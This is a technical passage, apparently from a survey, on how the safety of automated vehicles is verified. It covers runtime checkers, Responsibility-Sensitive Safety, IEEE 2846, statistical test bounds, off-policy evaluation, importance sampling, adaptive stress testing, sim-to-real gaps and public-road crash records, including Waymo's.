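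- *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) splits the planner into separate behaviours, each of which has to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. A verifier compares this trajectory with the worst-case movements of everybody else.
- *SanDRA* (2025) puts the check around a large language model that makes driving decisions. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to remove options that would break traffic rules, and the full range of legal movements to remove those that could end in a collision.

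*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) gives a weaker guarantee to make learning practical. Its method trains a car to cross intersections while making others brake as little as possible, and uses traffic predictions to rule out dangerous actions during learning. It assumes that other drivers follow a known statistical pattern and are not hostile. An improbable action by another driver can therefore make the method fail, although the same action might be within the limits that Althoff's method considers.

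No such check makes a poor policy good. If a policy keeps proposing manoeuvres that fail, the car spends much of the journey braking.

### When the car sees the world wrongly

All these proofs start from a list of objects with positions and speeds. Online verification allows for small errors in those numbers, but not for a vehicle missing from the list. McDermid gave the example of a car mistaking two vehicles for one when one hides the other. He also warned that the planner and the checker are likely to share sensors because of cost, in which case the same error can affect both. Ron Chrisley of the University of Sussex objected that the method does not seem to account for how certain the car's identifications are.

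Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object. If each misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 30,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers can test each subsystem separately on recorded data, which keeps the amount of data needed manageable. The argument is weakest in assuming independence, because fog or low sun may affect both subsystems at once.

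Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, propose a safety argument that does not rely on most of the perception software. They want a checker small enough to verify completely, because proof takes a lot of work. The verified operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code and needed some 200,000 lines of proof. But a small checker with its own simple perception would either brake for snowflakes or overlook a motorcycle. In Certified Control, the complex system therefore has to supply evidence that its proposed action is safe, and the checker only tests that evidence. Testing the evidence is much easier than finding it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one.

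Their main example uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever reflects each beam. A reflection from 40 metres away is physical evidence that nothing blocks the line to that point. The complex system removes reflections from snow, selects points that cover the lane ahead and sends them to the checker. The scanner signs each reading cryptographically, so the system can select readings but cannot invent them. The checker confirms that:

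- every point is at least a stopping distance away
- the points reach all four edges of the lane's cross-section
- no two neighbouring points are further apart than a fixed limit.

It follows that no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted spacing lies within the stopping distance. Jackson and colleagues verified the checker's code by hand and used a logic solver to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points. The checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the evidence has 2,162, although all but 98 of those are in general-purpose libraries.

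The team tested the checker on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted the evidence when confetti fell on a clear path. When the team altered the software to discard the reflections from a cable, the missing points left a gap in the evidence, and the checker did not allow the car to continue.

The guarantee is narrow. The checker can miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the scanner's points, and it can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. The experiments covered only obstacles in the lane, and Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules for crossing traffic. The guarantee also depends on the scanner and brakes working correctly. If a fault prevents the complex software from assembling good evidence, the car can brake unnecessarily. The method requires a system that bases its decisions on reasons it can present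 for checking. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands doesn't provide such reasons.

### People who break the rules

The experts' other main complaint about online verification was that it assumes other road users obey the law. Chrisley argued that a victim's family would take little comfort in knowing that somebody else had strictly caused the collision if the car could have predicted the illegal move and avoided it. A child running into the road is one example. Chrisley also understood the method to restrict the car to legal manoeuvres, even where a harmless infraction would prevent a pile-up.

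Pek and colleagues can drop an assumption for anyone who violates it. Once a driver crosses into an oncoming lane, the prediction for that driver includes illegal lane changes. This protects the car from what the driver does next, but the proof does not cover a violation that leaves too little time to react. The 2020 study also included a pedestrian crossing illegally while looking at a phone, and the team set up the prediction to expect such behaviour. Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield doubted that a car's sensors could recognise that a pedestrian was using a phone.

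When another driver fails to respond properly, RSS's rule about avoidable crashes requires the car to look for a manoeuvre that avoids the collision without breaking its duties to anyone else. The search assumes that the other driver will keep braking, accelerating or swerving in the same way. This does not guarantee that the car will avoid a crash, because the other driver may do something different or no safe manoeuvre may exist.

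Dropping the legal assumptions for all road users would protect against all rule-breakers, but the predictions would then include the possibility that any oncoming car swerves across the centre line. Methods of this kind have to give up some of that protection so that the vehicle can keep moving.

### Who sets the assumptions

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers in RSS, because they determine how cautious a car is and who is responsible for a crash. So far, industry has done more of this work than regulators have. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in a set of scenarios. IEEE (2026) reports that all eight voting members of the standard's working group are companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Zoox, and that regulators occasionally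 attend as observers. In April 2025 the group published a separate guide, IEEE 3321, which helps developers choose and justify numerical values. In May 2026 it published an amendment to the standard, IEEE 2846a, which adds more scenarios and kinds of road user.

According to the scope statement on IEEE's *WG* web page, IEEE 2846 does not cover perception errors or guarantee that the overall system is safe. Li and colleagues add that the standard contains no test procedure and does not prescribe how the automated vehicle should behave. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a counterpart that would specify what people nearby may reasonably expect from the automated vehicle. Such expectations matter if a fail-safe check can make a car brake for no visible reason.

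Cars from two careful manufacturers can also be unsafe together if the manufacturers use different numbers. Suppose company A assumes that no car ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s², and its car keeps 64 metres behind a car from company B that can brake at 8 m/s². If B's car brakes fully from 30 m/s and A's does only what its rules require, A's car hits it at about 44 km/h. Li and colleagues prove more generally that vehicles that are each safe with a common set of reference vehicles may still be unsafe with one another. They propose that a regulator publish the reference set and that each developer show that its vehicle is safe with every vehicle compatible with that set. A larger reference set leaves fewer compatible vehicles, so more vehicles can meet this stricter condition.

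Recorded traffic is a less arbitrary source for the limits a proof assumes. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives limits on movement for four IEEE 2846 scenarios, along with a measurable rate at which the behaviour occurs. This makes the assumptions easier to defend but introduces a probability into the proof. If one emergency stop in 10,000 exceeds the assumed braking rate, the theorem covers only the other 9,999, and engineers need statistical evidence to bound the risk from the exception.

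## Trial runs and simulation

Engineers can bound an automated car's failure rate by running it many times under representative conditions, without analysing its neural networks or writing equations for its surroundings. They use the same statistics to bound how often other drivers brake harder than a proof assumes, which requires observing a sample of drivers.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so engineers look for the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

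(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 runs without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the probability were higher, fewer than one in 20 series of 1,000 runs would be free of failures. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The reasoning also works when some runs fail. With k failures, engineers find the p at which k or fewer failures would occur in only 5% of tests. This value is the Clopper–Pearson bound.

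| Failures in 1,000 runs | Observed rate | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.69% |

Showing that a failure probability is small takes many test runs. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs with no failures, or 4.7 million with one failure.

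### Averages and quantiles

Many tests produce a score instead of a pass or fail. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true average. At confidence level 1 − δ,

true average ≥ observed average − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the square root, which is the margin of error, is 0.039. If the scores average 0.90, the true average is above about 0.861 at that confidence level. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

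Hoeffding's inequality uses only the limits of the scores, so its bound must hold for the widest spread those limits allow. Knowing more about the scores can give a tighter bound. For example, if every score is either 0 or 1 and 900 of the 1,000 runs score 1, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower bound of 0.883. Hoeffding's margin is b times as large for scores between 0 and b as for scores between 0 and 1.

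A quantile bound needs even less information. Suppose engineers make 59 runs of the cruise controller and the smallest gap in any of them is 12 metres. If more than 5% of all trips had a smaller gap than that, the chance that none of the 59 runs did would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So, at 95% confidence, at least 95% of trips keep a gap of 12 metres or more. With 58 runs the chance would be 5.1%, which is too high for 95% confidence. The same guarantee for 99% of trips takes 299 runs. None of these bounds limits how bad the remaining trips are.

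Engineers can also bound the whole distribution at once with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which has the same margin as Hoeffding's. If 2% of 1,000 runs have a gap under 5 metres, at most 5.9% of all trips do, and the same margin of 3.9 percentage points applies simultaneously to every other distance.

### When the bounds hold

All these calculations assume that:

- The runs are independent. If a simulator without any randomness repeats 50 starting scenes 20 times each, engineers have 50 results and not 1,000. With no failures, the bound is 5.8% instead of 0.3%.
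- The runs come from the conditions of use. If it rains on 10% of trips but every test takes place in dry weather, 1,000 clean runs are compatible with a car that fails on every wet trip.
- The system stays the same. If engineers fix a fault after run 600, they have 600 runs of an old version and must start counting again.
- The engineers fix the stopping rule beforehand. A controller that fails in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-run test without a failure. If the engineers may repeat the test up to ten times and report the first clean result, the chance rises to 40%.

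Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend setting the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions in a written test plan before the first run. They warn against adding runs until enough succeed, and about less obvious problems such as the light changing at sunset during a day of robot trials. Engineers who want to stop early can use confidence sequences, bounds that stay valid no matter when the test ends.

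### Judging a new policy from old data

Running an untested policy may be expensive or dangerous. Off-policy evaluation uses records gathered under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) derives from such an estimate a lower bound on the new policy's average return, where return is the total reward collected in a run.

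Suppose a website's old policy shows advertisement A to 90% of visitors and B to 10%, while the new policy does the opposite. Advertisement B will be nine times as common under the new policy, so each recorded visit with B counts nine times, and each visit with A counts one-ninth. For a run with many decisions, these ratios multiply:

weighted return = R × ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ)/π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where R is the recorded return and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that a policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. Nobody needs a model of how visitors behave, because their behaviour is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio.

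The product can become enormous. After 20 decisions in the advertising example, a single run could have a weight of 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. This is a problem because Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible value, even if no run ever comes close to it.

Thomas and colleagues tested Hoeffding's inequality on the mountain car problem, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, using 100,000 recorded runs of 20 steps each. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but values above a billion were possible, so the inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1.

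Thomas and colleagues capped every weighted return at a limit c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a valid lower bound on the true one, and its margin depends on c instead of the largest possible value. But if c is too small, the cap lowers the average too much. They used a twentieth of the data to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound, because choosing c on the same data would invalidate the confidence level. On the mountain car runs, the best cap was around 100, and the bound rose to 0.154.

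They also tested the method on a simulator built from a large company's website data. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per run of 20 advertisements and the new one 0.086, an improvement of 12%. The method could guarantee 0.077 clicks per run with data from 2 million runs, just above the old policy's result, and 0.0803 with data from 5 million. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes the requirement as prohibitive for robotics. It proposes resampling from a learned model of the surroundings, which needs less data but achieves the stated confidence only approximately.

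Later methods relax other requirements. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calculates confidence intervals without knowing the old policy that generated the data. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses conformal prediction to produce a range that contains the new policy's reward with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction sets the width of the range from the errors on past data.

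Driving logs contain information about an action only if the old policy sometimes took it. A conventional cruise controller always responds to the same readings in the same way, so its logs can't show what would have happened if it had braked earlier. Missing actions can only reduce the estimate, so the lower bound of Thomas and colleagues remains valid, but it can be too low to be useful. The bound also covers only the average return, so even a high bound does not rule out occasional collisions.

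Testing many candidate policies against the same records weakens the guarantee further. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a learning algorithm that accepts a new policy only if the lower bound on its performance is high enough, with an error probability of at most δ. The paper originally gave 2δ as the maximum error probability over k rounds of testing, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. With δ at 5%, the error probability over ten rounds could therefore be as high as 50%.

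### Robots tested a few dozen times

Physical trials need people to reset the scene and supervise the robot. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), robot manipulation researchers often have only 10 to 60 trials and frequently don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Ten trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 26%, at 95% confidence.

Vincent and colleagues sought the tightest possible bound from a small number of trials. They tested policies trained by behaviour cloning, in which a network imitates human demonstrations, but their method treats the policy as a black box, so it applies equally to reinforcement learning. It improves on the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is usually more cautious than its stated confidence level requires because the number of successes can only be a whole number. Their method adds a random number between 0 and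 1 to the count, which makes the confidence exactly 95%. The drawback is that two laboratories with the same results get slightly different bounds.

In their main experiment, a robot had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. When the team added objects that were not red, the robot succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, and the lower bound on its success rate was 64%. When they added another red object, it succeeded in 4 of 50, with a lower bound of 3.5%. For a user who needs a 60% success rate, these bounds support deploying the robot in the first setting but not in the second.

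The team also checked whether the bounds hold as often as they should. They changed colours in five simulated tasks, used 1,000 runs to establish the true success rate for each, and calculated 100 bounds from 40 runs apiece. Depending on the task, 90% to 97% of the bounds were correct, close to the intended 95%. The plain average of 40 runs was too high about half the time. The effects of the colour changes would have been hard to guess. Performance fell badly when the team recoloured a can and the floor, but hardly changed when they recoloured a cube that the robot had to lift.

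*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that a team at Toyota Research Institute does 50 physical runs for each combination of task, policy and condition. The runs are in random order, and the evaluators aren't told which policy is running. The same team warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise". The survey recommends about 100 physical runs to report a single success rate, which gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points either way.

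Comparing two policies can take fewer trials if evaluators score partial progress, such as whether the robot grasped the cup before it failed to pour. The survey describes a sequential test that checks the evidence as trials accumulate, accounts for the repeated checks, and stops once the evidence is sufficient. Graded scores reduced the number of physical trials by about 45%. In one comparison, 18 trials with a continuous score established a difference that would have taken 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring.

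The lowest score in a small sample is easily mistaken for the worst case. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) evaluated a policy for a racing video game on rules such as a speed limit. They scored each run on each rule, with a positive score if the run satisfied the rule and a negative score if it broke it, and recorded the average and lowest scores over 100 runs. If the runs are independent, we can be 95% confident that at most 3% of runs would score below the lowest of the 100. This bound applies only to the fixed conditions that all the runs shared, since they differed only through the policy's own randomness. Sakano and colleagues state that they did not try to cover the range of possible situations or look for rare failures.

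### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to estimate a small failure probability. Engineers make dangerous situations more frequent in the simulator and then correct for having done so. Let x be everything random in a run, P(x) its probability in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The failure probability is

p = E_q[F(x) × P(x)/q(x)],

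where F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over test runs. The ratio is the same correction as in off-policy evaluation, applied to traffic instead of the policy.

Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car hits it in 1% of those cases and never has a collision otherwise. The true probability of a collision is one in a million per trip. In the test, engineers simulate an emergency stop on half the runs, so each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs they expect about 50 collisions, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million. They would need 50 million runs to expect 50 collisions in ordinary simulated traffic.

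The method requires q(x) to be positive for every x that could lead to a failure. If the engineers simulated only emergency stops, they would miss every collision with a merging lorry, and the estimate would be too low. A positive but very small q for these collisions is almost as bad, because the test may never produce one, and if it does, that run may outweigh all the others combined. Good importance sampling therefore requires some prior idea of how the system fails.

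### Training traffic to test a car

Feng, Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the test traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). The vehicles around the one being tested normally follow patterns from recorded human driving. Every tenth of a second, a neural network sets the probability that the most critical nearby vehicle will make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as a sudden lane change. All other behaviour keeps its natural probability, so the ratio P/q equals 1 at most steps. This stops the weights from growing out of control on longer drives.

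The network is meant to produce crashes. Its reward is zero if the run ends without a crash and negative if the car crashes. The size of the penalty depends on the crash's importance weight, because crashes with large weights make the estimate unreliable. The network learns to make likely failures more frequent, because doing so reduces their weights.

Ordinary traffic contains almost no information about crashes, so in a related experiment Feng and colleagues removed the uncritical moments from the driving data and joined up the rest. They discarded 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps. A network trained on the remaining data learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

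To measure the speed-up, the team counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
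| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | About 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | About 180,000 times |

On the two-lane motorway, the team also ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and the two methods gave matching crash rates, types of crash and impact speeds. The car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the trained traffic, but the speed-up is smaller than that because the crashes have unequal weights, which makes their average less precise.

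In the track tests, a real car running the open-source driving software Autoware reacted to virtual vehicles. The figure of 25 million tests for ordinary traffic was calculated, since nobody ran that many on a track. An estimate from 156 tests also depends more heavily on the assumption that no unseen crash has a much larger weight.

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the crash rate in their model of natural traffic. If drivers cut in sharply twice as often on real roads as in the model, the true rate of the resulting crashes would be about twice the estimate. The tests varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather or other conditions, which the team left for later work.

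### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for one failure at a time. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve at the last moment and leave no way to avoid a crash. A useful search therefore has to find the most likely failures.

In this method, a learning agent chooses everything the system can't control, including wind, sensor noise and the actions of other road users. The agent earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for improbable moves. If each penalty is the logarithm of the move's probability, the penalties sum to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so the highest-scoring sequence is the most likely path to failure. The search needs no access to the system's internal workings, and one version only needs control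 of the simulator's random number generator.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, and reported the near collisions they found to its developers. A variant runs an old and a new system side by side and looks for situations in which only the new one fails. This is useful for checking software updates, which can introduce new failures even when they lower the total number.

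*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. In that study, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the earlier tree search. The later *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) found that the search tended to return crashes that no car could have avoided and to repeat the same few types. Adding knowledge about driving to the reward produced a wider range of failures.

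In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) point out that an agent rewarded for likely moves may learn to make only likely moves and never reach a failure. They tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, without giving the agent hints such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian. Their algorithm found failures in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

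A successful search gives only a lower limit on the failure rate. If it finds a sequence of events that ends in a crash and has a probability of one in 10 million, the total failure probability is at least that high, but it could be far higher because thousands of other sequences may also end in crashes. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the network's objective in the experiment on discarding uncritical moments was to cause as many crashes as possible. This produced instructive examples but no estimate of the crash rate, which came only from the experiments with importance weights.

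### From the simulator to the road

Every bound from simulated runs is a bound on the failure rate in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. Because of this gap, a car may crash in simulation but not on the road, or the reverse.

Comparing outcomes is the most direct way to measure the gap, but it is too coarse for rare failures. Suppose a car completes 3 million simulated runs without a failure, so its simulated failure rate is below one in a million. Engineers then repeat 1,000 of these runs on a track and get the same outcome every time. By the zero-failure rule, the simulated and real outcomes differ in less than 0.3% of cases. The bound on the real failure rate is the sum of the two, about 0.3%, which the 1,000 track runs would have given on their own.

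Engineers can learn more from each track run by comparing physical quantities, such as positions and speeds, with those in simulation. If they can justify the claim that simulated gaps are never more than a metre too long, a 3-metre gap in simulation guarantees at least 2 metres on the road. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024) use a similar bound at every step in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*. Their simulation-gap function γ(x, u) bounds the difference between the next state predicted by a simple model and the one produced by a detailed simulator, given state x and command u. A proof can then treat this difference as a bounded disturbance.

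The approach still relies on the detailed simulator, because Sangeerth and colleagues collected their data from simulators, not physical robots. They tested it on a simulated pendulum and a small simulated wheeled robot. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) extends the method to simulators with random behaviour, where the limit applies to the average next state and holds only with a stated probability. The gap then widens the disturbance in the final bound and lowers the confidence in that bound. If the limit on each of three state variables has a 1% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence is at least 97%.

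Simulation can reduce the number of physical trials needed to estimate an average success rate, even if the simulator is inaccurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few physical ones, which it uses to correct the simulator's error. Suppose a robot succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated runs. Engineers also run 100 cases both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 90 of the simulated runs and 84 of the physical ones. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 86%.

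The precision of this estimate depends on how often the paired results disagree. If they disagree in 10 of the 100 pairs, the variance of the differences is about 0.096, compared with 0.134 for the physical results alone, so simulation makes the estimate more precise. If they disagree in 20 pairs, the variance is about 0.196, and the engineers would get a better estimate from the physical results alone. A correctly calculated bound remains valid in both cases, because a poor simulator only makes it wider. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that such pairing saves up to a quarter of the physical trials when simulated and real results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated.

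### The 2026 standard for virtual testing

WMG's *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023) recommended a qualification process for simulators so that regulators could trust the results of virtual tests. WMG and Transport Canada later led work on the international standard ISO/PAS 34506, which ISO (2026) published on 7 October. It sets out criteria and procedures for assessing a virtual test environment, the complete set-up in which developers test an automated driving system.

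Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists three levels of qualification: the simulation environment's performance, how developers built it, and how testers use it. Assessing use separately makes sense because a simulator that accurately reproduces braking on dry motorways may be inaccurate for a snowy roundabout.

The standard covers both open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the software processes data such as a recorded drive, and its commands don't affect what it receives next. Such a test can reveal a missed pedestrian, but not a small steering error that grows over time. While preparing the standard, ISO gave simulated models and software as the main examples and said the scheme might extend to tests with real hardware or a whole vehicle. The track tests by Feng and colleagues, with a real car among virtual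 ones, are whole-vehicle tests.

The standard's published scope excludes validating individual models, such as those of a sensor or the vehicle's movement, so a manufacturer needs separate evidence that its simulated radar behaves like the real one. The standard also does not evaluate the driving system itself. According to Highways News, the new United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible, and the standard can support the evidence they submit but does not replace those requirements.

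## Records from public roads

On public roads the traffic, weather and sensor readings are real, so a bound based on a fleet's driving record doesn't depend on the quality of a simulator. But serious crashes are rare. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet has to drive a great distance before anyone can compare its record with that figure.

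### How many miles it takes

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, treats each mile as a run that either causes a death or doesn't. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, that would take 12.5 years.

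Allowing for some failures, or asking for an improvement on human drivers, makes the distances much longer:

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', from a record with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
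| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the margin of error. After x deaths, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.96/√x of the estimated rate, so a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths, which take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the fleet really is 20% safer, a test of 11 billion miles has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while a test of 5 billion miles has only a 50% chance. If the fleet were 5% safer, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require 215 billion miles.

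Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because they depend on the assumption that the human death rate is known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and it could fall further as cars improve. They concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone before release that their cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Injuries and minor crashes are common enough to measure with a large fleet.

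### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, Butler and Finelli and, separately, Littlewood and Strigini argued that testing alone could not demonstrate the low failure rates expected of the most critical systems. A common target in aviation is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. This earlier work called such targets "ultra-high reliability", according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

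Butler and Finelli also considered building a system from several redundant versions, so that it fails only if they all fail together. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a tiny number, but that number is the system's failure rate only if the versions fail independently. Confirming their independence would take about as much testing as the redundancy was supposed to save. The same objection applies to the two supposedly independent perception subsystems in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

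Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed RSS partly because they considered road testing infeasible. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours and thought society would expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Checking a rate of one death per billion hours would take on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence triples that. They added that other drivers react to what a car does, so every change to its planning software would require collecting the data again.

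The factor of a thousand is a judgment about what the public will accept. Showing that a car is as safe as human drivers takes a thousandth of the distance. Their point about software changes applies to any safety target.

### Counting evidence from before the road test

RAND's calculation leaves out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road, including evidence from proofs, simulations and tests of the emergency braking system. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence. An assessor uses it to choose a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible death rates, and then updates those probabilities as the miles accumulate.

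The prior is hard to write down. An engineer might be able to defend "I am 90% confident that this car meets its safety goal", but not a complete curve that assigns a probability to every possible death rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient curve adds assumptions that nobody has justified. When the data contain few or no deaths, those assumptions can largely determine the answer.

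Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, requires only the partial statement. Infinitely many priors agree with it, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim. Let p be the death rate per mile that the assessor wants to rule out exceeding, ε the stricter rate that the engineers aimed for, and θ the prior confidence that they achieved it. For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts the probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. A car far more dangerous than p would soon give itself away, whereas one slightly more dangerous than p is the hardest to expose. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

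θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose p is the human rate, 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the engineers' target rate, ε, is 100 times lower. If θ is 90%, the starting odds are 9 to 1 in the car's favour. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean record has to multiply the starting odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. Over n miles it multiplies them by about e^((p − ε)n), which reaches 2.1 at 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

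| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Factor by which the odds must grow | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |

If the assessor initially gives the car even odds of meeting the limit, the Bayesian method requires almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated. A more sceptical assessor needs considerably more. The Bayesian 95% is the assessor's probability that this particular car meets the limit, which RAND's confidence level is not.

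The saving of 206 million miles therefore depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car, and on how often similarly verified systems have proved free of dangerous faults. A new kind of car has little such history, so 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement is a bold starting point. Without further prior evidence, the method also cannot justify a claim stricter than ε, however many miles the car drives without failure.

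A recorded death greatly increases the mileage needed to support a safety claim. After one death, claiming a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles requires about 1.15 billion miles under an ordinary 95% bound. The conservative method requires 3.9 billion, even with the 90% prior.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same areas and counts every crash regardless of who caused it.

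| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on three crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

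The reduction varies widely by type of crash. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had about 404. For crashes with pedestrians, the figures were 7 and 93. For rear-end crashes, they were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and include those in which another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent.

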